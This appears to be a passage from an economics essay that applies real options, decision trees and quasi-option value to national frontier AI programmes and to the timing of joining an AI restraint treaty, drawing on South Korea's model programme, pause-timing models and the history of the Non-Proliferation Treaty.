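*Reflections on What Financial Economics Can and Can't Teach Us* (Lucas, 2023) argues that governments should usually take the price of risk from markets. A government can borrow cheaply for a risky project because taxpayers will cover any loss, which makes them "conscripted equity holders". Market prices can also be observed, whereas the results of a model of citizens' preferences depend heavily on the analyst's choices. In one such model, the extra return required for risk is 0.3% a year if the analyst uses the variability of national consumption, and 5% if the analyst uses the variability of a typical individual's consumption.

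Few governments adjust the discount rate for each project's risk. Gollier identifies France as the only country that now requires it. The French discount rate is 1.2% plus 2% times the project's beta, which measures how strongly its benefits rise and fall with national consumption. An expected benefit of €100 in ten years is worth €89 today if beta is zero and €60 if beta is 2. Norway used a similar system from 1997 to 2012, but an official report recommended a single rate, partly because interested parties could influence the estimates of risk.

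The same reasoning can raise a programme's value. If the programme in the example gained when citizens' incomes fell, it would reduce each citizen's cost of risk by about €90. A national model would work like insurance if it were most useful when a foreign supplier cut off access and the economy suffered. The state should value that benefit above its average, and commercial profits that arrive mainly in a boom below their average. Both adjustments can follow from the same attitude to risk, but they require different discount rates.

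### A listed AI developer as the twin

Defenders of market pricing now have a better twin security than they had a year ago. On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI laboratory to list its shares, and its business is much closer to a frontier AI programme than that of a chipmaker or a company with many other products. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) gives an offer price of $83, an opening price of $111.50 and a closing price of $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

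The company's share price could track the part of a national programme's value that depends on conditions across the industry. If businesses are willing to pay more for frontier models, or if training becomes cheaper for everyone, both the company and the programme should gain.

The price is hard to use even for that purpose. *Fortune* reported in December 2026 that the shares had fallen below the offer price within a week, but were about 45% above it by 4 December, at roughly $120. If the twin in the two-outcome example rose from 83 to 120 while the possible outcomes stayed at 180 and 60, the value of the right to build would rise from 9.6 to 25. Negotiators who calculated that value two weeks apart could get very different figures, each correct when it was calculated. They could agree to use an average price, but then the state could no longer buy the matching portfolio for the agreed sum.

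The share price may also move in the opposite direction to the value of a national programme. If Anthropic pulls ahead of its rivals, its shares should rise, while a national programme that starts later may be worth less. Strong competition among AI companies could lower their profits but still benefit a country whose firms and hospitals buy AI cheaply. A state would also count higher tax revenue and gains to users, which do not go to shareholders. Arnold and Shockley defend real options analysis wherever investors want managers to maximise net present value, but citizens want more from a government than an AI company's profits.

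The state can learn nothing about its own engineers from the share, and probably little about the value of a model under its own control. The illustrative calculation below keeps the two market cases and the 60% chance of technical success, and adds a 10% chance of a crisis, unrelated to the twin's price, in which a working national model would be worth an extra 200. The state learns how all three turn out before it decides whether to build.

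In the good market case, the right is worth

0.6 × (0.1 × 250 + 0.9 × 50) = 42.

In the bad market case, the state builds only in a crisis, and the right is worth

0.6 × 0.1 × 130 = 7.8.

At the market's prices, the right is worth ⅓ × 42 + ⅔ × 7.8 = 19.2, compared with 10 without the security benefit. The one third and two thirds come from the share price, but the government has to estimate the 60%, the 10% and the 200 itself. If it puts the benefit in a crisis at 400 instead of 200, the right is worth 31.2, and no movement in Anthropic's share price would show which estimate was better.

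## Valuing a national AI programme with a staged decision tree

The last calculation took two figures from a share price and three from the government's own judgement. Decision analysts are willing to use judgement for all five. In their view, a state can use its own probabilities and payoffs to value a programme where no market price exists, if it sets out what it will learn at each stage and what it can still decide afterwards. Smith (2005), in *Alternative Approaches for Solving Real-Options Problems*, notes that decision analysts have long included options in decision trees as "downstream decisions". Smith and McCardle (1999), in *Options in the Real World*, report that many oil and gas companies already evaluated exploration and development projects this way when they began to consider option pricing as a possible improvement.

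Smith also gives a practical reason for modelling a project's uncertainties one by one. Copeland and Antikarov's procedure combines them all into a single volatility figure. Smith argues that the procedure overstates this figure because it treats everything the owner will ever learn as if it were learned in the first year. For one oil field, the procedure gives a volatility of 46.6% a year. Smith finds that 25.5% fits the field's cash flows better, and the lower figure cuts the value of the owner's options from about $40 million to just under $20 million.

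### Solving the tree from the end

A decision tree has two kinds of branching point. At a decision node, the state chooses a branch, such as paying for a training run or stopping. At a chance node, the state has no choice, and each branch has a probability. Every path through the tree ends in a payoff.

The analyst values the tree by backward induction, also called rolling back the tree. This starts at the final stage, because the state cannot tell what a training run is worth until it knows what it would do with the resulting model. At each chance node, the analyst averages the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. At each decision node, the analyst keeps only the most valuable branch.

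The following programme is illustrative and has three stages. Payments and payoffs are in the same unit, and there is no interest.

| Stage | Cost | What may happen | Value of the programme just before this payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and staff | 10 | Succeeds with a chance of 0.6 | 8 |
| Frontier training run | 30 | Succeeds with a chance of 0.5 | 30 |
| Deployment | 60 | Worth 300 or 40, with equal chance; the state learns which before it pays | 120 |

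The last column comes from working backwards. If the training run has succeeded, the state will deploy the model when it is worth 300 and shelve it when it is worth 40, so the right to deploy is worth

½ × (300 − 60) + ½ × 0 = 120.

One step earlier, the state pays 30 for an even chance of holding that right:

0.5 × 120 − 30 = 30.

At the start, it pays 10 for a 60% chance of reaching the training run:

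0.6 × 30 − 10 = 8.

Now suppose the state commits itself in advance to all three payments, whatever happens. It pays 100 and has a 30% chance of a working model, which is worth 170 on average:

0.6 × 0.5 × 170 − 100 = −49.

The freedom to stop is therefore worth 57. Most of that comes from stopping after a failure, so a government unwilling to close a failed programme would have little reason to start this one. If the first stage fails, the state saves the remaining 90, which is worth 36 on average. If the training run fails, it saves the 60 for deployment, which is worth 18. The right to shelve a working model that turns out to be worth only 40 adds 3.

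The programme is a compound option, meaning an option on another option. The first payment may give the government the right to make the second, which may in turn give it the right to deploy. Borison's *Real Options Analysis* gives multi-stage research and development as an example of an investment that suits real options theory.

Each layer makes the value proportionally more sensitive to the final payoff. If the best payoff doubles from 300 to 600, the value of the right to deploy rises from 120 to 270, slightly more than double. The value after the first success rises from 30 to 105, and the starting value rises from 8 to 53, which is more than six times its original level.

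### What renunciation costs at each stage

A state that renounces this programme before starting gives up 8. If it renounces after the first stage succeeds, it gives up 30, and after the second succeeds, 120. If it waits until it learns that the model will be worth 300, it gives up 240. If either of the first two stages fails, it gives up nothing by renouncing.

The price rises with success, but the state does not profit on average just by continuing. Paying 10 for the first stage gives it a 60% chance of holding a right worth 30, for an average of 18. This equals the original 8 plus the 10 it spent.

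The timing does matter to another government that wants to pay for the renunciation. It could pay 8 before the programme starts. If it waited for the result of the first stage, it would have a 60% chance of owing 30, or 18 on average. An early agreement saves the two governments a combined 10, the cost of the first stage.

Past spending does not affect these values. By the time it has a working model, the state has spent 40, but the right to deploy would be worth 120 even if the first two stages had cost 400. If a change in the market then cut the best payoff to 100, the right would be worth ½ × (100 − 60) = 20. A state that demanded 40 to recover its costs would be asking for twice the value of the right it was giving up.

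For the same reason, a state may sensibly continue a programme that it should never have started. With a best payoff of 200, the programme has a starting value of −7, so the state should not start it. But if the state has already paid for the first stage and succeeded, continuing to the training run is worth 5. Negotiators may therefore find that a state with computing power and staff in place wants compensation for giving up a programme that looks like a mistake.

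### Testing the starting value

The starting value of 8 is fragile. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Input, with its original value | Lower input | Starting value | Higher input | Starting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first stage succeeds (0.6) | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7 | 11 |
| Chance that the training run succeeds (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
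| Chance of the better payoff (0.5) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 15.2 |
| Cost of the training run (30) | 20 | 14 | 40 | 2 |
| Better payoff (300) | 200 | 0 (do not start) | 600 | 53 |
| Worse payoff (40) | 0 | 8 | 60 | 8 |

The state should not start if all three chances are ten percentage points lower, but the programme is worth 29.5 if they are all ten points higher. Few governments could estimate these chances for a frontier AI programme to within ten points. The worse payoff makes no difference as long as it is 60 or less, because the state would then gain nothing by deploying the model.

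The better payoff probably leaves the most room for disagreement. The state has only a 15% chance of reaching it, so each extra unit of payoff adds only 0.15 to the starting value. But unlike a probability, the payoff has no upper limit, so a ministry that expects AI to transform the economy can justify almost any price for renunciation by raising it.

The tree also uses the state's own odds for the last stage, where Smith and Nau would use market prices if they were available. They may be, because the payoff from a working model probably depends partly on general demand for AI, which investors price. If a claim paying one unit of money only in the good case cost one third of a unit today, as in the earlier example with a twin security, the starting value would be −4 and the state should not begin. A government with no twin security for the whole programme should still check whether it has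 one for the last stage.

### Stages in South Korea's programme

South Korea launched a national AI programme with formal stages in June 2025. Its goal was a homegrown model with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The science ministry chose five teams that August and put about 200 billion won ($136 million) into chips, data and staff, according to The Korea Times (2025). It planned to review the teams every six months and reduce them to four, then three, and finally two in 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Budget Invested in GPUs, Data, and Labor Costs*.

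The ministry soon departed from that plan. In January 2026 it dropped two teams instead of one (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). It then held another call and added a start-up, Motif Technologies, according to DigitalToday. In August it eliminated Motif. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark, while the three surviving teams had scored 37, 35 and 31.

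In the illustrative tree, each stage clearly succeeds or fails. In South Korea, success depended on how officials weighted the results. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert opinion for 35 and users' opinions for 25. The gaps between the first and last teams were 4, 2.4 and 5 points respectively, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. With gaps that small, a different weighting might have kept a different team. An analyst who estimates the chance of passing such a stage therefore has to predict partly how the judges will decide.

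Costs rise far more steeply than in the example. The ministry expected to spend about 120 billion won renting chips for the three remaining teams for six months. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes a separate frontier project for which the government has set aside 4.7 trillion won, about 39 times as much. Of this, 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 Nvidia Vera Rubin chips and 0.8 trillion to training data. Participating companies must match the state's investment.

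Cheap early stages are useful if they help the government decide whether to pay for the expensive one. The South Korean stages may have done this only in part. Each team had about 1,000 chips, and the participating companies told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require concentrating resources in one place instead. A team's results with 1,000 chips may be a poor guide to its chances with 10,000. Dividing the chips among rivals also slows each of them down, and the illustrative tree leaves out this delay.

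The teams that passed the early stages also did not secure the right to the last one. The science minister told parliament in October 2026 that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier project to the two finalists. It decided to hold a new open competition instead because supplying so many chips might look like favouritism, as 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. This keeps the compound option intact for the state, which can still use what the finalists learned if they enter the new competition. A company deciding how much of its own money to spend on an early stage would value the option less.

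South Korea's National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. It includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and skilled staff to begin developing a top-tier model, according to *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입* (박, 2026). The frontier project is due to start in March 2027, so the state is close to the point in the tree where it decides whether to pay for the training run. If it renounced the project now, the 200 billion won spent on the first stage would not affect the price of renouncing it, but the engineers and methods that money produced would raise the price.

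### A frontier that moves while the state builds

The tree uses a fixed payoff of 300, but other developers keep improving their models while the state is still buying chips. South Korea's 95% target was relative to the leading models, so it became harder to reach each time they improved. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports that the government acknowledged a dramatic change after Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model in preview in April 2026. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told the newspaper that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different" and asked the government to state what the new project should achieve.

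Even a slow decline in the better payoff can make the illustrative programme not worth starting. Suppose each of the first two stages takes a year and this payoff falls by 10% a year. It is then 243 by the time the state can deploy, and the programme's starting value is about −0.6. If the state has already passed the first stage, continuing is still worth about 16.

But progress elsewhere can also make a national model more valuable. South Korea's science minister argued that the gap between countries with and without frontier AI could become far wider. If progress doubled the better payoff to 600 and cut the chance of a successful training run from 50% to 22%, the two changes would roughly cancel out and the starting value would still be 8. An appraisal that includes only one of these changes will be badly wrong.

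The payoff also depends on which other models the country can use. Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, report that the United States hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China about 15%. They conclude that many countries would gain far more from using AI widely than from joining the race to build it. A government that agrees should count as payoff only the value a national model would add beyond that of the foreign models it could use instead.

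Suppose a foreign model would give the state 200 of the 300 in the good case, at no cost, for as long as the state has access to it. With access, the national model adds only 100. Without it, the national model adds the full 300. If *a* is the chance of losing access, the starting value is

0.15 × [*a* × 240 + (1 − *a*) × 40] − 28 = 30*a* − 22.

The 28 is the expected cost of the first two stages, since the state always pays the 10 and has a 60% chance of paying the 30. The programme is worth starting only if the state thinks the chance of losing access is at least 73%. The case for a national programme may therefore depend more on the reliability of foreign suppliers than on the skill of the country's engineers.

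An analyst could add a chance node for each of these uncertainties, but the tree would become unmanageable. Smith calculates that a tree with two branches at each of ten steps has 1,024 endpoints and one with 30 periods has more than a billion nodes. A lattice, which merges paths that arrive at the same value, needs only 465 nodes for 30 periods, but it works only if the future depends on where the project stands now and not on how it got there. This condition is doubtful for a national AI programme, because a state that has spent three years training engineers differs from one that has spent three years waiting, even if both face the same market.

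Smith suggests simulation for problems with many uncertainties. The analyst simulates thousands of possible futures and uses them to estimate the value of continuing at each decision point, given the conditions at that point. The state continues the programme only if this estimate exceeds the value of stopping. The method can account for a moving AI frontier and uncertain access to foreign models, but not for a rival that changes its plans in response to the programme.

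### Waiting compared with a pilot

The tree begins with a choice between paying 10 and renouncing the programme. A state could also wait to see how the frontier develops, or pay for a small pilot first. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (September 2026) gives a way to compare these choices. In its model, the value of using AI is the organisation's own capability multiplied by the level of the outside technology. A pilot raises that capability, while waiting leaves it unchanged.

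The same reasoning applies to a state in the following illustrative example, which again ignores interest. The full programme costs 100. Next year the frontier will stand at either 100 or 150, with equal chance. The state's capability is 0.8, so the programme would be worth 80 or 120. If the state waits, it builds only in the better case, and its right is worth

½ × (120 − 100) = 10.

A pilot costs 6 and raises capability to 1.0, so the programme would be worth 100 or 150. The right is then worth

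½ × (150 − 100) − 6 = 19.

The pilot adds 15 to the value of the later decision, before subtracting its own cost, so the state should run it if it costs less than 15. Faster progress raises this limit. If the frontier will instead stand at 125 or 175, the right is worth 20 after waiting and 50 after a pilot, so the state should pay up to 30 for the pilot. Rapid technological change may therefore be a poor reason for a government to put off all preparation.

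Faster progress can be a reason to delay the full programme. In the model, a system installed today captures only a fraction of later improvements. Suppose capability is 0.8 now and would be 1.0 after a full deployment, and that later adoption has a 50% chance of being worthwhile. A rise in the expected frontier then makes waiting more attractive relative to deploying immediately if the installed system would capture less than 40% of that rise. A state that buys 10,000 chips of one generation should estimate how much of the next generation's progress it could use without buying again.

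In the paper's numerical example, the best choice depends on this fraction and on the average future frontier. If that frontier is 1.8 times today's level and an installed system captures a fifth of later progress, the pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and immediate deployment −0.098. If the system captures four fifths, immediate deployment is worth 0.358 and is the best choice. If the average future frontier is only 1.4 times today's level, the pilot is worth −0.103 and waiting is better, with a value of almost zero.

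These figures are illustrative, and the author works for a firm that invests in AI. The model assumes that the organisation knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot. In the state's example, if the pilot had only an even chance of raising capability, it would be worth 11.5 instead of 19, barely more than waiting. Below 40%, the state should wait. The main model also leaves out competitors, who could take the opportunity while the state was running its pilot.

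A state that would have run the pilot gives up 19 when it renounces the full programme, while one that would only have waited gives up 10. The pilot earns nothing by itself in this example, so the first state would lose the same 19 whether a treaty banned only the full programme or the pilot as well.

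## The value of delaying accession to a restraint treaty

A state that is eligible to join a restraint treaty can join now, or wait and perhaps join later. Joining is hard to reverse even if the treaty allows withdrawal, because engineers find other jobs, laboratories close, and a government that leaves soon after signing loses the trust of its partners. This is a reason to wait if the state expects to learn something useful to its decision.

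Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a similar case about AI regulation in general. They argue that nobody can yet predict what transformative AI will do and that regulatory regimes are hard to change once adopted. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the expertise to regulate later. They oppose a treaty prohibiting frontier AI development and think it has no realistic chance in the near future. They also warn that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure testing. Treaty inspections also take years to set up, so although their argument may favour signing late, it also favours starting talks early.

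### Quasi-option value in two periods

The mathematics comes from two 1974 papers on the permanent development of natural sites, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by Claude Henry. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) gives a short two-period version, which also applies to treaties if joining a treaty is substituted for developing a site.

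Let *d* be 1 if the state has joined and 0 if it has not. Its benefit is B₁(*d*) in the first period and B₂(*d*, θ) in the second, where θ is something it does not yet know, such as whether its own AI programme would succeed. E stands for the average over the possible values of θ. A state that joins now can expect

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

If it waits but expects no news, it will later take whichever choice looks better on average:

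V\*(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

If it will learn θ before it chooses, it can take the better choice in each case:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

The quasi-option value is V̂(0) − V\*(0). It is never negative, because a state that receives news can always ignore it. The news does not change V(1), because a state that has already joined cannot act on it.

In Fisher's version, a site developed late is worth as much in the second period as one developed early. A treaty may give latecomers worse terms, and the following illustrative example allows for that. Joining now is worth 20 to the state. If it waits, there is a 30% chance it will learn that its own programme is worth 60, in which case it stays out. Otherwise it learns that the programme is worth nothing and joins late, on terms worth 10. Waiting is therefore worth

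0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25.

Without news, the best the state could do after waiting would be to stay out for good, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 on average. The quasi-option value is therefore 25 − 18 = 7, which is enough to change the decision. Joining now is worth 20, more than waiting without news (18) but less than waiting with it (25), so the state should wait only if it expects to learn.

The gain from waiting instead of joining now is only 5. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, would call the 7 the option value and the 5 the value of information. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, so its quasi-option value is 5. Fisher argues that the environmental and financial measures are formally equivalent, but they agree only when the state would have waited even without news. Here it would not have, so the two measures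 differ, and the financial one, like the OECD's, is 5. The 5 is the useful figure for a government that wants to persuade the state to join at once, because a payment of that size would compensate the state for giving up the chance to wait.

Waiting is less attractive if the news may not come in time. If the probability that it does is *q*, waiting is worth 18 + 7*q*, and the state should wait only if *q* is above about 29%.

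The value of delay also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the site. If a state can learn what its own programme is worth only by building it, getting that information requires doing what the treaty would restrain.

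The few estimates of quasi-option value differ widely. Fisher and Hanemann worked out a partly hypothetical case of mountain land in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefits at $3.111 billion from developing the land and $0.763 billion from preserving it, and the option value at $0.328 billion. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests were worth to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, the cost of committing at once instead of a year later came to more than 75% of what people would pay. For most states, the estimates of 60 and 20 probably deserve more scrutiny than the 7.

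### Two opposed irreversibilities

The same mathematics can support joining early. If the irreversible act is training a dangerous AI system, restraint keeps later decisions open and therefore has the quasi-option value. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by letting time pass. Development is risky because it is irreversible, while waiting delays benefits that people want soon. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous.

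Koh and Sanguanmoo also think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because stronger models had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal by building them. The lack of significant harm is weak evidence about a small risk of catastrophe, since a gamble with a 1% chance of disaster ends without one 99 times out of 100.

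A state can keep both choices open for a while by staying outside the treaty without building anything. The two irreversibilities conflict only if the state builds while it waits, or if its absence leads other states to build.

Economists have studied this conflict most closely in climate policy. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls unrecoverable spending on emission cuts a sunk cost, and the permanent damage they prevent a "sunk benefit". Ignoring the sunk cost biases an appraisal towards acting now, while ignoring the sunk benefit biases it towards delay. In his simplest model, where harm is proportional to the stock of pollution and future harm per unit is uncertain, the sunk cost outweighs the sunk benefit. With a 4% interest rate, 20% volatility and no expected growth in harm per unit, a government should wait until that harm is twice the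 level at which an ordinary appraisal would approve the policy.

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, weighs the risk of permanent environmental damage against the risk of wasting money on pollution controls that prove unnecessary. Pindyck summarises Kolstad's 1992 model, in which the stock of pollution is permanent. In that model, faster learning means society should emit less now if emission cuts have no sunk cost, but it could justify either lower or higher emissions now if their cost is even partly sunk.

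*Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of global warming fails the standard conditions under which expected learning calls for more caution. The working-paper version also adapts an empirical climate model and finds that, for most parameter values, a society that expects better information should cut emissions less today. One explanation is that a country that has emitted too much can usually compensate by emitting less later, so a permanent stock of pollution may not limit its later choices much.

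Catastrophes change this result, because no later restraint compensates for them. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, object that Kolstad treated the chance of catastrophe as unaffected by what people did. When they let it rise with the stock of greenhouse gases, the case for early cuts became stronger and the fear of wasted investment mattered less. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) also reports that under realistic climate assumptions the irreversibility of emissions typically dominates, which supports introducing a carbon tax soon. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

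Theory alone therefore does not determine whether a state should join a treaty early or late. That depends on whether the state could later correct a mistake made outside the treaty. A government can close a disappointing AI programme, but it cannot recall a model that thieves have copied or that has escaped human control. In that respect AI is more like Narain and Fisher's catastrophe than ordinary pollution, although the probabilities are much harder to estimate.

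### Adding a risk of catastrophe

Suppose that waiting adds a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would cost the state 1,000. The expected loss is 10, so waiting is worth 25 − 10 = 15, and the state should join now for 20. The break-even added risk is

(25 − 20) ÷ 1,000 = 0.5%.

The break-even risk is 0.05% if the loss would be 10,000, and 5% if it would be 100. It also depends on the prospects of the national programme. If the chance of good news is 40% instead of 30%, waiting is worth 30 before accounting for a possible catastrophe, and the state should accept up to 1% of added risk. If the chance is 20%, waiting is worth no more than joining now, so the state should join now if waiting adds any risk.

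This calculation should include only the risk that the state's own accession would remove, which may be very little for a small state. If risk were proportional to AI computing capacity, and all countries staying out added 1%, a country with a hundredth of the world's capacity would add only 0.01% by staying out. Its expected loss would be 0.1, and waiting would be worth 24.9. Winter and Bullock similarly doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the overall risk while authoritarian states continued their research.

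Computing capacity is an imperfect guide to influence. The Netherlands has little of it but is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Small contributions also add up. If a hundred equal states each stayed out because each added only 0.01%, together they would add the full 1%. Each would end up with 15 instead of the 20 it could have had if all of them had joined.

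Even a risk that the state cannot influence can lower the value of waiting. Pindyck notes that the chance of a catastrophe that ends everything works like a higher discount rate. A 20% chance of such an event before the state's second decision would reduce the value of waiting from 25 to 0.8 × 25 = 20. Joining now would then be just as good as waiting, provided that the treaty's benefits arrived immediately.

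### When a pause in AI development is worth most

How much risk a delay adds depends on when it happens. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines the timing of pauses in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that dominates the best human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

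A month's pause gives safety researchers time to learn things that will make every later model safer. Meanwhile, the models already in use remain dangerous. Gan measures the net value of a short pause, per month, as

*mA* − *w*,

where *A* is the total hazard still ahead, *m* is the rate at which safety research reduces it, and *w* is the monthly hazard of standing still. A total hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so 75% corresponds to 1.386. At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is only 0.002, which gives a value of 0.117. A one-month pause then lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%.

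A month's pause is worth less the later it comes, because current models grow more dangerous as the frontier advances and less hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. From about month 16, a pause with the usual safety effort does more harm than good. Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last three months, so a government that waited for clear signs of danger might see them only when a pause could do little good.

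A later pause could be better because safety research may become more productive when researchers can work with stronger models, and because lessons from early models may not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety research.

| Productivity of safety research at the end | Early knowledge that still helps at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
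|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both conditions hold, and even then by only three percentage points. The results are sensitive to the assumed pace of progress. If only half the early knowledge survives, lengthening the period from 18 to 36 months moves the best start from month 2.1 to month 21.3. A limit on monthly risk can also push the best date later, because an early pause may produce too little lasting knowledge to keep the final models below the limit.

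These findings weigh against delaying accession for any state whose absence would postpone the pause. If its absence postponed the pause by one month, the added risk would be about three percentage points, six times the break-even figure of 0.5%. But this estimate assumes a starting risk of 75%, which is high. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%. Scaling the hazard down to those levels, while keeping Gan's other assumptions, reduces the added risk to between 0.4 and 0.8 percentage points. The break-even risk lies inside that range, so two governments that accepted mainstream estimates could reasonably reach opposite decisions.

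Gan's numerical results depend on an assumption about how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Gan set this effect so that one version of a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, again following the AI Futures Project. The model also assumes that laboratories obey the rules, and it represents rivals only as a fixed limit on delay.

A companion paper on agreements between countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), finds that growing computing power makes a pause harder to protect over time, because a country that secretly resumed development would need less time to reach the frozen frontier. A capable country that openly stayed outside would presumably become more threatening for the same reason. Members would then have more cause to bring it in, through better offers or heavier pressure.

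### What states gained and lost by joining late

For China, France and India, a cutoff date in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mattered more than the length of the delay in joining. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. It recognises as a nuclear-weapon state any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China and France had both done so, and they joined in March and August 1992 with their arsenals intact, on the terms they could have had 22 years earlier. India first tested a device in 1974. After that, it could have joined only by giving up nuclear weapons, and it has never joined.

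The join-now-or-wait example shows how much the terms of late entry matter. Each row uses the same 30% chance of a programme worth 60 and the same possible loss of 1,000.

| Value of late entry | Value of waiting, before any catastrophe | Added risk at which the state should join now |
|---|---|---|
| 20, the same as joining now | 32 | 1.2% |
| 10 | 25 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 21.5 | 0.15% |
| 0 | 18 | None needed |

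Once late entry is worth less than about 2.9, the state should join now even if waiting carries no risk. Founders who want early members can therefore make late entry less attractive instead of offering more for early entry. This threat works only if they would hold a latecomer to the worse terms, which is doubtful when they badly need that country to join.

Other states used the delay to keep a programme or to settle details. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, after dismantling six finished bombs. Brazil developed uranium enrichment outside the treaty and kept it when it joined in September 1998, since the treaty does not forbid enrichment. West Germany signed in November 1969 but ratified only in May 1975, after Euratom, the European nuclear agency, had agreed how inspections would work. Switzerland signed in 1969 and ratified in 1977. A state that signs early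 and ratifies late shows its support while it waits, but once it signs, international law obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

Latecomers also give up influence. France and China were members when the parties made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent in May 1995, and took part in the decision, but Brazil had not yet joined. Latecomers would probably lose more influence under an AI treaty, because its founders would have to decide which training runs to forbid and how inspectors should count chips.

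A treaty's threshold for entry into force can make waiting either harmless or very valuable. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states. Until a treaty reaches its threshold, a state that stays out misses few of its benefits. Close to the threshold, one state may be able to decide whether the treaty takes effect. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union had agreed terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization.

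Inducements to join may grow or shrink with time. Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1994, after bargaining for reactor fuel and security assurances, which Russia broke in 2014. China and India stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By then the protocol's restrictions on trade with outsiders had begun to take effect, so further delay would have cost them more.

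All these states had something the members wanted, whether warheads, emissions or a large market. A country with few chips and no frontier laboratory has much less to bargain with. If an AI treaty offered its members a share of computing power, the founders might already have divided it before such a country joined.

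## How rival states change the value of waiting

A state deciding whether to join a treaty now or later usually assigns a fixed probability to what its rivals will do. McDonald and Siegel modelled competitors this way, treating their entry as an event that might occur in any year. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* objects that such a model cannot explain why competitors enter when they do. A rival government has its own right to build, and the best time to use it depends on what that government expects the first state to do. Each may then resort to preemption, acting early to keep the other from acting first.

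### Option games

An option game is a model in which two or more holders of real options each choose when to act, taking the others into account. In a review of the field, Azevedo and Paxson (2010) trace it to work by Frank Smets in 1993. Seven years later, *Option Exercise Games* (Grenadier, 2000) still criticised standard real options models for ignoring rivals almost completely. A second article with the same main title (Grenadier, 2002) described the effect of competition on investment timing as "dramatic".

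Suppose a programme costs 130 and will prove to be worth either 200 or 80, with equal chance. Starting now is worth 10 on average. Waiting to learn the programme's value is worth ½ × (200 − 130) = 35, because the state would then build only if the value were 200. A state with no rival should therefore wait. But if a rival has the same opportunity and whoever builds first takes everything, waiting is worth only (1 − *q*) × 35, where *q* is the chance that the rival builds in the meantime. The state should then build now if *q* is above about 71%.

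The rival can make the same calculation. If each state tries to start just before the other, the race begins as soon as the programme's expected worth covers its cost of 130. The winner then gains almost nothing, and the 35 disappears. In this extreme case, the ordinary appraisal that real options theory was meant to improve is correct.

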